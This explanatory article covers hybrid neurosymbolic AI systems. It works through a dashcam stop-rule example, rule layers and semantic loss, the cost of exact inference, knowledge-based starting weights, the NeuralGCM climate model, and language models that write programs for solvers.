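# Hybrid AI systems: combining neural networks with hand-coded and symbolic modules

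## What is a hybrid system, and how can knowledge be put into it?

A hybrid AI system joins a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data, to a module whose behaviour people have specified, such as a set of rules, an equation, a solver or an ordinary program. The field that studies such systems, neurosymbolic AI, goes back to at least the early 1990s, and papers on it have multiplied since about 2021, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Researchers combine the two because they fail in different ways. Neural networks pick up patterns in messy data, but they are hard to inspect and become unreliable on questions far from their training data. Rule-based programs are easy to follow and apply general knowledge to new cases, but nobody has managed to write enough rules to cover photographs or everyday language. Researchers have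 long argued over whether combining them works better than training larger networks on more data.

### Networks, rules and interfaces

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. For example, a network might take the pixel values of a dashcam image as input and output two numbers between 0 and 1, one for "red light" and one for "pedestrian".

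The weights start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. Training improves them using examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A loss function turns each error into a number. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.08 for a probability of 0.92. Calculus then gives the rate at which the loss would change if each weight alone increased slightly, and these rates together are called the gradient. Each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over many thousands of images. Nobody writes down what a red light looks like, and the knowledge ends up spread across the weights. A single weight rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

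A symbolic module applies explicit steps to quantities with defined meanings. A very small example is the rule "If there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop." Its two inputs are each true or false, and anyone can work out what it will do in all four cases. But it cannot process a photograph, so it depends on a neural network to supply those inputs.

The interface is the point where one module passes its output to another. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a usable interface in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. The network's output must be in a form that the symbolic module can process, and its meaning must be compatible across both modules. The first condition is usually easy to meet. For example, one line of code can force an output to lie between 0 and 1, but that does not make the number behave like a probability in later calculations.

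### The dashcam example

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving task to show how the parts of a hybrid system work together. The task is a simplified form of BDD-OIA, a dataset that Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) presented in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets, and crowd workers labelled each clip by choosing from four possible actions and 21 reasons for those actions.

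An even simpler version of the task has one network with two outputs, "red light" and "pedestrian", and one rule: the car stops if either or both are present, and otherwise goes. (Marconato and colleagues also include green lights.) *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) has fuller rules, which add stop signs and other obstacles and exclude moving forward and stopping at the same time. Under these rules, a red light implies stopping, but the car may also stop for a reason that isn't listed.

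Suppose that for one image the network outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". If the two are independent, the road can be in four states:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| present | absent | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| absent | present | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| absent | absent | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

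The "stop" rows add up to 0.92, which is the system's probability that the car should stop. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, propose a general form of this calculation as the definition of neurosymbolic inference. For every possible assignment of values to the symbols, the calculation multiplies a logical term (here 1 where the rule gives "stop" and 0 where it gives "go") by a belief term from the network. It then adds up the products, or integrates them when the quantities are continuous. The paper lists 26 existing systems that fit this formula with different choices of logic and belief.

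Those choices affect the answer. In Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic the numbers are degrees of truth, and "or" adds them and caps the sum at 1, so the same two outputs give 1 instead of 0.92. A cruder interface would round each output to true or false before applying the rule. That still gives "stop" here, but with outputs of 0.4 and 0.4 it gives "go", while the probability calculation gives a 0.64 chance that the car should stop. The probability calculation also assumes independence, and Marra and colleagues point out that other models do not.

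The interface also discards information. The rule receives two numbers, so a tree lying across the road affects it only if the tree changes one of them. Xu and colleagues point out that a driving network that maps the image straight to an action can in theory use everything visible, while an intermediate decision can only lose some of that information. The advantage of modules is that they break a large problem into smaller ones, and engineers can examine each module after a failure.

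### Three routes for knowledge

The most direct way to put knowledge into a hybrid system is to write it by hand, as with the stop rule. Someone who knows traffic law types the rule in one line, and the system applies it from the first image without learning it from examples.

Often the knowledge already exists as software. Suppose the car must also reach an address. Programs that find the quickest path through a road map are decades old and very good, so there is little reason to train a network to do the same. Instead, a network could estimate from camera images how many minutes each street will take, and an existing route planner could use those estimates to find the quickest route. The interface between the two would be a list of streets and their estimated travel times.

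Knowledge can also come from people's labels for a single module, which is called concept supervision. For example, annotators mark which images contain a pedestrian, and a detector learns from those labels, regardless of what the car should have done in each scene. Concept supervision is usually contrasted with end-to-end training, where the only labels are the final decisions, "stop" or "go", and the error signal has to pass back through the rule to reach the network.

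In the dashcam example, let r be the red-light output and p the pedestrian output. The probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), which changes at a rate of 1 − p = 0.8 as r grows and 1 − r = 0.1 as p grows. Training on an image labelled "stop" therefore pushes the red-light output up eight times as hard as the pedestrian output, even if the image shows a pedestrian and no light. As a result, the output named "red light" may come to stand for something else.

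A route planner gives no such smooth rates. Small changes in one street's travel time usually leave the route unchanged, but at some point the route switches altogether. Gradient training can still work with a planner in the loop, and Marra and colleagues list the belief that it cannot among the field's misconceptions. Some methods call the planner again on slightly altered inputs and estimate a training signal from the differences between the resulting routes.

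### Where the knowledge sits

The same knowledge can go into different parts of a system, and the choice affects whether it still applies once training is over.

A rule in a separate module runs on every image, and people can read and change it without retraining anything. The module can reject or repair an output that breaks the rule, but it can only act on what the network outputs, so it can't apply the rule to a pedestrian the network misses.

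Knowledge can also be put into the training loss. In this version, the network produces a third output, its own probability for "stop", and no rule runs afterwards. During training, the loss includes a penalty for breaking the rule. If the outputs are 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.6 for "stop", the probability that they agree with the rule is 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.4, or about 0.58. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability, 0.54. Raising "stop" to 0.95 cuts the penalty to 0.13, so training pushes the "stop" output up. This method is called semantic loss and is on De Smet and De Raedt's list. After training, only the weights remain. Marra and colleagues stress that such a penalty encourages compliance but cannot guarantee it on new inputs, because training may trade it off against other errors.

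A designer can also set the weights directly. For example, a unit can compute "or" by multiplying each of its two inputs by 10, adding the results, subtracting 5 and applying the standard logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.007 with neither input present, 0.993 with one and very nearly 1 with both. If training continues, the weights may change, so the rule is then a starting point rather than a fixed constraint. A network's structure can also hold knowledge, though it is usually vaguer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so it need not learn separately what a red light looks like in each corner. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes this as implicit knowledge about invariance.

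The last place to put knowledge is in the training labels. Xu and colleagues trained their network on 21 reasons as well as four actions, using the loss L = L_A + λL_E, where L_A measures errors in the actions, L_E measures errors in the reasons, and λ sets how much the reasons count. They argue that "slow down, because the light is red" is much richer supervision than "slow down" alone. People's knowledge of driving went into the choice of the 21 reasons and the annotators' marks, and the network itself runs no traffic rules.

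### Sorting the arrangements

McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre (1999), in *Hybrid Neural Systems*, divided hybrid systems into three types, and researchers still use this classification. A modular hybrid consists of self-contained neural and symbolic components that communicate, like the dashcam network and its rule. In a unified hybrid, the network carries out the symbolic task itself, without a separate symbolic module. A transformational hybrid converts a symbolic representation into a neural one or the reverse, for example by extracting rules from a trained network.

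Schmid (2026), in *Hybridization Beyond Modularity*, keeps the unified and transformational groups but leaves out modular systems, arguing that nearly every complex AI system now combines several components. That seems to describe engineering practice accurately. But the modular group is still useful for judging whether people can inspect, test or replace a part of a system, which depends on the part having a boundary.

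The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a finer scheme in a 2020 lecture, with six types:

1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic: symbols go into a network and symbols come out, as in machine translation.
2. Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. In AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, a tree search calls networks that suggest moves and evaluate positions.
3. Neuro | Symbolic: a network turns raw input into symbols and a symbolic module reasons over them, as in the dashcam example.
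4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro: a symbolic program generates or labels the data on which a network trains. A computer algebra system might supply solved equations.
5. Neuro_{Symbolic}: rules provide the template for the network's structure.
6. Neuro[Symbolic]: a network contains a symbolic reasoning engine.

Other writers draw the boundaries between the last three types somewhat differently, and one system can fit several types. Type 1 is very broad. It includes any chatbot, even one that uses only a neural network to turn the question into a reply, because text is made of symbols.

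### Does a language model with tools count?

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, now routinely call calculators, search engines and code interpreters. Researchers disagree about whether this makes them neurosymbolic, and De Smet and De Raedt observe that the field has no generally accepted formal definition to settle the question. They take the strict view that the field is about the principled integration of neural learning with logical reasoning.

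*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Mättas, Järv and Tammet, 2026) counts a tool call as neurosymbolic only if the model produces a typed or executable artifact, such as a query, a program or a proof, and an explicit operator then runs or checks it. A model that writes a Python program for an interpreter to run meets this definition, but one that fetches a web page and reads it does not. Some cases are harder to classify. The survey treats function calls as mere tool use by default, although a call with typed arguments looks much like a small program.

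Chiatti and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the symbolic component can be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. Marcus (2026), in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, goes further and calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, neurosymbolic. His evidence is leaked source code with a central component of 3,167 lines, largely nested if-then conditions with 486 branch points. This shows that a lot of conventional code surrounds the model. Marcus also claims that the product works well because of this code and not the model's scale, but testing that would require comparing the effects of the two separately. If containing if-then code were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost any commercial product that uses a neural network would qualify.

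*Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, takes an intermediate view. It accepts language models with tools as a valid form of symbolic integration but objects to leaving tool use up to the model. The model may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore a result that contradicts its first guess. The paper proposes an architecture in which formal conditions trigger the call and the solver's answer is final. This objection is more about how far to trust such a system than about what to call it.

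A hybrid system is one in which at least one neural network and at least one human-specified module both contribute to the output. This broad definition suits questions about explanation and reliability, which arise for a coding agent as much as for a logic-based classifier. An interpreter that computes the answer to a user's question counts as a contributing module, but code that only displays the answer does not. A network that is trained with a rule in its loss but runs alone afterwards falls just outside the definition, although it belongs to neurosymbolic research and makes a useful comparison. Because the definition is so broad, a result about one arrangement may have little bearing on another. For example, a proof checker's ability to reject every invalid proof is no evidence that a language model will use a search engine well.

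## How do people write knowledge in by hand?

A rule like the dashcam stop rule can run as a layer on top of the network, act as a penalty during training, or set the network's starting weights. People usually turn equations, such as those for the physics of the atmosphere, into a program with a neural network inside it.

### A rule layer over the network's outputs

The best-known rule layer is DeepProbLog, a programming language. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built it by extending ProbLog, an older logic language in which each fact can carry a probability. Their extension lets a neural network supply those probabilities. The stop rule takes two lines:

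```
stop(Image) :- red_light(Image).
stop(Image) :- pedestrian(Image).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and two lines with the same conclusion act as an "or". Let x be the image, c an assignment of true or false to every concept, K the rules and y an answer. If the rules settle the answer for every assignment, as they do here, the probability of an answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every c that entails y under K.

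With 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the sum for "stop" is 0.92, as before.

Listing every assignment soon becomes impractical, so DeepProbLog computes the same number differently. It collects the rules relevant to the question and runs the network on the image. It then rewrites those rules as one logical formula, here "red light or pedestrian", and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit on the network's outputs gives the answer.

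Compilation is needed because adding the probabilities in an "or" rule can count some cases twice. Adding 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian gives 1.1, since the case with both is included in each number. The compiler can rewrite the rule as "a red light, or no red light and a pedestrian". These two alternatives can never both be true, so their probabilities add. The two parts of the second alternative concern different concepts, so their probabilities multiply. The result is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

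The same circuit also produces the gradient. Each probability carries with it the rates at which it changes as the network's two outputs change, and the ordinary rules of calculus combine these rates:

| Part of the circuit | Probability | Rate for "red light" | Rate for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red light | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| no red light | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| pedestrian | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| no red light and a pedestrian | 0.02 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
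| stop | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Standard training methods carry the error signal from the bottom row back into the network's weights. The size of that signal depends heavily on the correct label. If the label is "stop", the loss is −ln 0.92, and it changes at a rate of 0.8 / 0.92, or 0.87, with respect to the red-light output. If the label is "go", the loss is −ln 0.08 and the rate is 0.8 / 0.08, or 10. A "go" label is also more informative, because it implies that both concepts are absent.

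Manhaeve and colleagues tested the language on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program contained the definition of addition, and the network had to learn to read the digits. For a pair labelled 8, the formula adds up nine combinations, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0. The system learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that sorted each pair into one of the 19 possible sums. With a small change to the program and no further training, it could also add three-digit numbers. The test favours a rule layer because the rule is complete and exactly right, while the ordinary network had to learn addition from examples.

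At run time, if no assignment of concepts supports an answer, that answer has a probability of exactly zero. The fuller driving rules forbid moving forward and stopping at the same time, so the system can't output both, however unusual the image. This guarantee covers only the step from concepts to answer, so it doesn't protect against the network missing a pedestrian.

### Rules as a training penalty

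Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed the penalty that the dashcam example used earlier. (This is a different Xu from the one who led the driving dataset.) For a rule α and network outputs p₁, p₂ and so on, the semantic loss is, up to a constant factor,

L = −log Σ Π qᵢ, summed over every assignment that satisfies α,

where qᵢ is pᵢ if the assignment makes concept i true and 1 − pᵢ if it makes it false. The sum is the probability of satisfying the rule if each concept is drawn independently from the network's outputs.

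Suppose a traffic signal always shows exactly one of red, amber and green, and the network outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 for them. Three assignments satisfy the rule:

| Assignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| only red | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336 |
| only amber | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| only green | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096 |

The total is 0.468, so the loss is −ln 0.468, or 0.76. The total rises at a rate of 0.04 with the red output, and falls at rates of 0.36 and 0.38 with the amber and green outputs. Training therefore hardly changes red and pushes the other two down. This works on unlabelled images, although a confident "green" would satisfy the rule just as well. In practice, the network is trained on the ordinary loss on labelled images plus the semantic loss times a chosen weight.

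On handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images, the semantic loss penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. However, an older penalty that rewards decisive outputs reached 96.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on a logical formula. When all the images were labelled, the semantic loss made little difference because the network already satisfied the rule almost perfectly.

The formula is more useful where valid answers are rare. Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the edges of the shortest path between two points on a small grid, with a penalty for marking edges that do not form a path:

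| Share of test cases | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| marked edges form a valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| every edge correct | 5.6% | 28.5% |

Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. The penalty clearly worked, but about three in ten outputs still were not paths, and a rule layer would have excluded them. Marconato and colleagues note that even if the semantic loss reaches zero in training, it might not stay there on new inputs. But engineers can discard the circuit after training, so the finished system takes little compute to run.

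Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, so their values are degrees of truth, not probabilities. In the product version, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is ab, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. The training loss is 1 minus the average degree to which the network's outputs and the correct answers satisfy the rules. This calculation evaluates the formula directly, without summing over all truth assignments, so it can be much faster.

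But the result may depend on how the rule is written. Suppose the traffic-signal rule is "at least one light is on, and no two are on together". With the same outputs, its degree of truth is 0.856 × 0.86 × 0.72 × 0.92, or 0.488. If the rule is instead "only red, or only amber, or only green", its degree of truth is 1 − 0.664 × 0.964 × 0.904, or 0.421. Both versions mean that exactly one light is on, and the probability of that is 0.468. The degrees of truth differ because product logic combines the parts of a formula as if they were independent, even when they mention the same light.

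When Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of the exactly-one rule, the first gave a value of 1 for every output and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither provided a useful training signal. Marconato and colleagues add that fuzzy formulas can reach their best value at points that do not correspond to any true-or-false solution.

Logic Tensor Networks use the rules at run time. They take the most probable concept values and choose the answer that best satisfies the rules. If those values already break a rule, for example because red and green are both on, no answer can fix that. Their guarantee is therefore weaker than a rule layer's but stronger than that of a network trained with semantic loss.

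### The cost of exact inference

DeepProbLog and semantic loss depend on the same calculation, called weighted model counting. A "model" here is an assignment of true or false values that satisfies a formula, and each model is weighted by its probability. With k true-or-false concepts there are 2ᵏ possible assignments, so the 21 reasons in the driving dataset would give about two million, and 300 concepts would give more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

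A clever algorithm can often avoid listing every assignment, but probably not always. Suppose each of the k concepts has a probability of 0.5. Every assignment then has probability 1/2ᵏ, so multiplying the probability of satisfying the rules by 2ᵏ gives the number of assignments that satisfy them. Any method that computes the probability exactly can therefore count solutions. Counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), meaning at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. Counting is also at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists, the standard example of a problem with no known fast algorithm.

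This result concerns the worst case, and many useful rules are easy to compute. If a car must stop for any of 300 hazards, the probability of stopping is 1 minus the product of the 300 probabilities that each hazard is absent, which takes a few hundred multiplications. Circuit compilers search for this kind of structure. For the exactly-one rule, they reduce the number of steps from roughly n² to roughly n, where n is the number of concepts. Engineers can compile a fixed rule once and reuse the circuit for every image, and each use takes time proportional to the circuit's size.

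For some rules, though, the circuit itself grows exponentially. Marra and colleagues point out that compiling, storing and repeatedly evaluating such a circuit can take a lot of time and memory, or be impossible. They mention KLay, which rearranges circuits to run in parallel on graphics processors, but running a circuit faster does not stop it from growing exponentially. Training time can rise sharply even on small problems. When Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog a sorting program with one decision left for a network to learn, training it to full accuracy took 11 seconds with lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six.

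Sampling is faster than exact calculation but gives only an estimate. The system draws concept assignments at random according to the network's outputs, applies the rule to each one, and counts how often the answer is "stop". With 100 draws in the dashcam case, the estimate would typically be within about 0.03 of 0.92. Sampling works much less well for rare answers. If the correct answer has a probability of only 0.001, as it might early in training, there is a 90% chance that all 100 draws miss it and provide no information about how to make it more likely. Researchers have developed better schemes, such as EXAL, which samples concept assignments that explain the correct answer and reweights them.

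A system can also stop an exact calculation early and keep certified bounds on the result. In the dashcam case, a search might start with the assignments in which the red light is present. All of them entail "stop", so the probability of "stop" is between 0.9 and 1. The search can end there if the task is only to determine whether stopping is more likely than not. Unlike a sampling estimate, these bounds are certain to contain the exact value, but on a difficult problem they may stay too wide to be useful.

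A third option is to train another neural network to imitate the symbolic calculation. A-NeSI does this with examples generated by running the rules. The trained network answers quickly, but its answers are only as good as its imitation, and imitation alone doesn't guarantee that forbidden answers get a probability of exactly zero. People would need to check how accurate the approximation is for each task.

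Marra and colleagues suggest that training and use may need different levels of precision. An approximate signal that is easy to compute is often enough to train a network, while certifying an output may require much more computation. Some systems for combinatorial puzzles and protein design therefore use a simplified calculation in training and a proper solver for the final prediction.

### Rules as starting weights

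An older method turns the rules into a network, which avoids symbolic inference. Geoffrey Towell, Jude Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier developed this method, called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), at the University of Wisconsin around 1990. Each rule becomes a unit, and each condition in the rule becomes a connection. For a rule with three conditions that must all hold, each connection might have a weight of 4. The unit adds the weights for the conditions that hold, subtracts 10, and applies the logistic function. If all three conditions hold, the result before the logistic function is 2 and the output is 0.88. If only two hold, the result is −2 and the output is 0.12.

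The moderate weights help with training. In the earlier example with weights of 10, the outputs were so close to 0 and 1 that the logistic function was nearly flat, which left almost no gradient for training. The function is about sixteen times steeper at a total of 2 than at 5. KBANN also adds connections with weights near zero from inputs that don't appear in the rules, so that the network can learn missing conditions. The network then trains on examples in the usual way.

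The best-known test of KBANN was recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell's machinery starts to copy a gene. The researchers had 106 DNA sequences from bacteria, half of them promoters, and a set of rules based on the biological literature. The rules required exact matches at particular positions, and on their own they recognised none of the 53 promoters. They were still useful as starting weights. The researchers trained each network on all but one sequence and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 106. KBANN made 4 errors and a standard network made 8. The gap is small in absolute terms, but it suggests that rules too strict to use directly can still help a network find the right features.

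KBANN does not guarantee that the network will follow the rules at run time, because training can change every weight. This helps when the rules are only roughly right, as they were for DNA promoters, but it is a serious drawback when a rule is a safety requirement.

### Equations around a learned part

In science and engineering, the most reliable knowledge often takes the form of equations. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a bioreactor, a tank in which cells grow. Chemists know that any mass entering the tank must either stay in it or leave, but they have no good formula for how fast the cells grow under different conditions. A hybrid model therefore keeps the mass-balance equations fixed and learns the growth rate from data.

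Suppose the equations specify that every gram of new cells uses up two grams of sugar. If the network overestimates the growth rate, the model will predict too many cells and too little sugar, but it will always subtract two grams of sugar for each gram of cells it adds. Samadi and Schuppert argue that hard physical laws belong in these fixed equations, because how closely the model followed a learned law would depend on the amount of data. Rules of thumb can reasonably go in the learned part.

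NeuralGCM, a Google model of the atmosphere, applies this design on a much larger scale (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*). It starts from the structure of a conventional general circulation model, the kind of simulator behind most weather forecasts and climate projections. Such a model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how air moves between them. Clouds and many other processes are smaller than a box, so conventional models approximate them with formulas that scientists tune by hand. NeuralGCM keeps the equations and replaces those formulas with a neural network.

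The coded part tracks seven quantities, including temperature, surface pressure and water vapour, and computes how gravity, pressure and the Earth's rotation change them. The learned part works on one vertical column of air at a time, using the same weights for every column. Its inputs include the column's state, the incoming sunlight and the temperature of the sea below, and its outputs are the rates at which small-scale processes are changing each quantity. At each time step, a solver adds the coded and learned rates of change and moves the simulation forward. To save computing time, the learned part typically updates its rates only once per half hour of simulated time.

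In earlier hybrids, researchers trained the network separately and then inserted it into a simulator, where small errors compounded and often made the simulation drift or crash. Google's team wrote the equations in a language that calculates gradients automatically, so they could train the network inside the running simulation. They ran the model forward, compared the result with ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, and passed the error back through hundreds of time steps. They started with six-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to up to five days.

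The team tested NeuralGCM on 732 forecasts for 2020, a year outside the training data. For the first one to three days, the lowest errors came from its most detailed version and from GraphCast, a purely learned model from Google DeepMind. For forecasts of up to 15 days, a version that produces many possible outcomes beat the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on almost every measure. NeuralGCM's weather maps were sharper than those of the purely learned models, though still blurrier than ECMWF's. NeuralGCM also kept a more realistic balance between wind and pressure than GraphCast, whose errors on this measure grew as forecasts got longer.

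For climate, the team supplied historical sea temperatures and simulated 40 years. Only 22 of 37 runs finished without breaking down. These followed the observed warming and had smaller regional temperature errors than conventional climate models in the same kind of test. In a one-year simulation, NeuralGCM produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in the ERA5 record and 40 in a far more detailed physics-based model. NeuralGCM also needs much less computing power. It simulated 70,000 days in 24 hours on one of Google's AI chips, while the detailed model managed 19 days on 13,824 processor cores. Much of that difference comes from NeuralGCM's coarser grid.

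The 15 failed runs show the limits of the built-in equations. These equations apply at every step, and only they can carry air or moisture sideways, because the network works within single columns. But they don't constrain what the network adds, and Kochkov and colleagues list obeying physical constraints and avoiding instability among the remaining problems. Also holding the globe's average surface pressure fixed, which in effect stops the simulated atmosphere from gaining or losing air, made a large difference. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) used a version with this constraint, and all 37 runs were stable from 1980 to 2023.

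### NeuralGCM in a warmer world

Climate projections need a model to work in conditions outside its training data. Kochkov and colleagues found that NeuralGCM behaved reasonably when they raised sea temperatures by 1 or 2°C, but not by 4°C. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) tested a later version more thoroughly in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. In their long simulations with seas 4°C warmer, air near the surface warmed by 0.75°C per degree of sea warming, compared with 1.05°C in conventional models. Rainfall rose by 4.1% per degree, compared with 3.4%. The team considers these global averages broadly comparable and attributes the weaker warming to the model's lack of land feedbacks.

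Higher up, the results were worse. The model cooled the tropical air around the base of the stratosphere too much, and in the southern hemisphere it moved the main westerly winds towards the equator, while conventional models move them towards the pole. Chen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the cooling. In the historical record, the lower atmosphere warmed while the stratosphere cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss. NeuralGCM has neither gas as an input, so the network probably learned that the two changes go together. It then reproduced the pattern when only the sea had warmed. Correct equations for air movement could not prevent this, because the mistake was in the learned part.

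NeuralGCM no longer stands out for its decades-long stability, as it did in 2023, because ACE2, a purely learned model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), can also simulate several decades. Both took part in AIMIP, a 2026 comparison of AI climate models. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) concludes, as its subtitle indicates, that a model that reproduces the training record is not necessarily physically consistent. Google also develops WeatherNext, a separate family of models for ordinary forecasting, and reports that WeatherNext 3 cuts some errors in rainfall forecasts by up to 50% compared with physics-based systems.

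The hybrid has done particularly well on rainfall over long periods. *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation* (Yuval, 2026) describes a version whose rainfall component was trained directly on satellite observations, because reconstructions such as ERA5 are unreliable for rain. In simulations lasting several years, its average error was 40% lower than that of leading climate models. Its grid boxes are about 280 km wide, which Yuval says is too coarse for operational forecasts. Even so, a partnership between the University of Chicago and India's agriculture ministry used NeuralGCM in a 2025 pilot to predict the start of the monsoon. The model also needs little computing power, which makes very large experiments possible. *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires* (2026) reports 1,000 simulations of the two months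 around the fires, each with a very slightly different starting state.

Other groups are changing which parts are coded and which are learned. *NeuralOGCM* (2025) applies a similar design to the ocean, but also lets training adjust physical parameters inside the equations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the ICON-A climate model that uses data to find a new equation for a small-scale process. Scientists can read this equation like any other formula.

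In November 2026, Ai2 announced NeuralGCM+, an open-source successor that will simulate the atmosphere and ocean together. Google is contributing about $5 million and a further $1.8 million in cloud credits (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The model is meant to project the climate 5 to 50 years ahead, and part of the planned work is to make it reliable in a warmer world.

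## How does a neural network work with existing software?

A neural network can work with existing software, such as calculators, route planners, logic solvers and proof checkers, in four ways. The network can write a program or formula for the software to run. The software can run on its own and call the network only when it can't continue. The software can grade the network's attempts during training. It can also run inside the network, between two layers.

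### The network writes and the software runs

In 2022, language models could often break a word problem into sensible steps but then got the arithmetic wrong. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for "program-aided language models", has them write programs instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. The prompt contains a few word problems, each solved by a short Python program. The model writes a similar program for a new problem, and an ordinary Python interpreter runs it.

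One of the paper's examples is about a bakery. It bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. How many loaves are left? The formalisation, meaning the translation into a language that the software accepts, could look like this:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

The interpreter computes 200 − 132 + 6, and the system answers 74. When the model reasoned in words, it subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them. It computed 200 − 132 − 6 correctly and got 62. The interpreter would also have returned 62 if the model had put the same minus sign in the program, because the software only guarantees the calculation and the model still has to describe the situation correctly.

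PAL helped most when the numbers were large. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, OpenAI's Codex model solved 72.0% with programs and 65.6% with reasoning in words. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. The scores fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with words. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, so most of the failures came from arithmetic.

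*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to logic puzzles, which often need trial and error or a process of elimination that is awkward to write as a list of steps. The model only describes the problem, and a separate solver finds the solution. For a puzzle about five books on a shelf, each book gets a position from 1 to 5, and the model writes "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" as blue > yellow. A constraint solver then searches for positions that satisfy every condition, and a last step turns the result into an ordinary answer. Logic-LM uses four solvers for different kinds of problem.

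| Test | GPT-4 reasoning in words | GPT-4 with Logic-LM | Formalisations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (deductions about fictional characters) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| FOLIO (problems written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The system fell back on reasoning in words when a formalisation did not run, which happened for two thirds of the law school puzzles. The PrOntoQA result is more worrying because every formalisation ran and about one in six still led to a wrong answer, so on this test GPT-4 would have done better without the solver. The solver was more useful for long chains of reasoning. On another set of deduction problems, Logic-LM's advantage over reasoning in words grew from 7.1% for questions that needed no deduction steps to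 39.4% for the hardest group, which needed up to five.

Later systems keep this basic design and try to improve the translation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes two successors. CLOVER breaks a sentence into its simplest statements before translating it, and VERUS-LM uses feedback from the reasoning engine to correct faulty formulas. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) gives each solver its own language-model agent, which writes the formalisation and corrects its syntax when the solver returns an error. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), the model first builds a graph of a problem's objects and constraints, then translates it into code for a solver such as Microsoft's Z3. If the code fails, the model revises it until it runs or the time limit expires. The paper describes the output as a rigorous formal proof, but the proof covers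 only the code that the model wrote.

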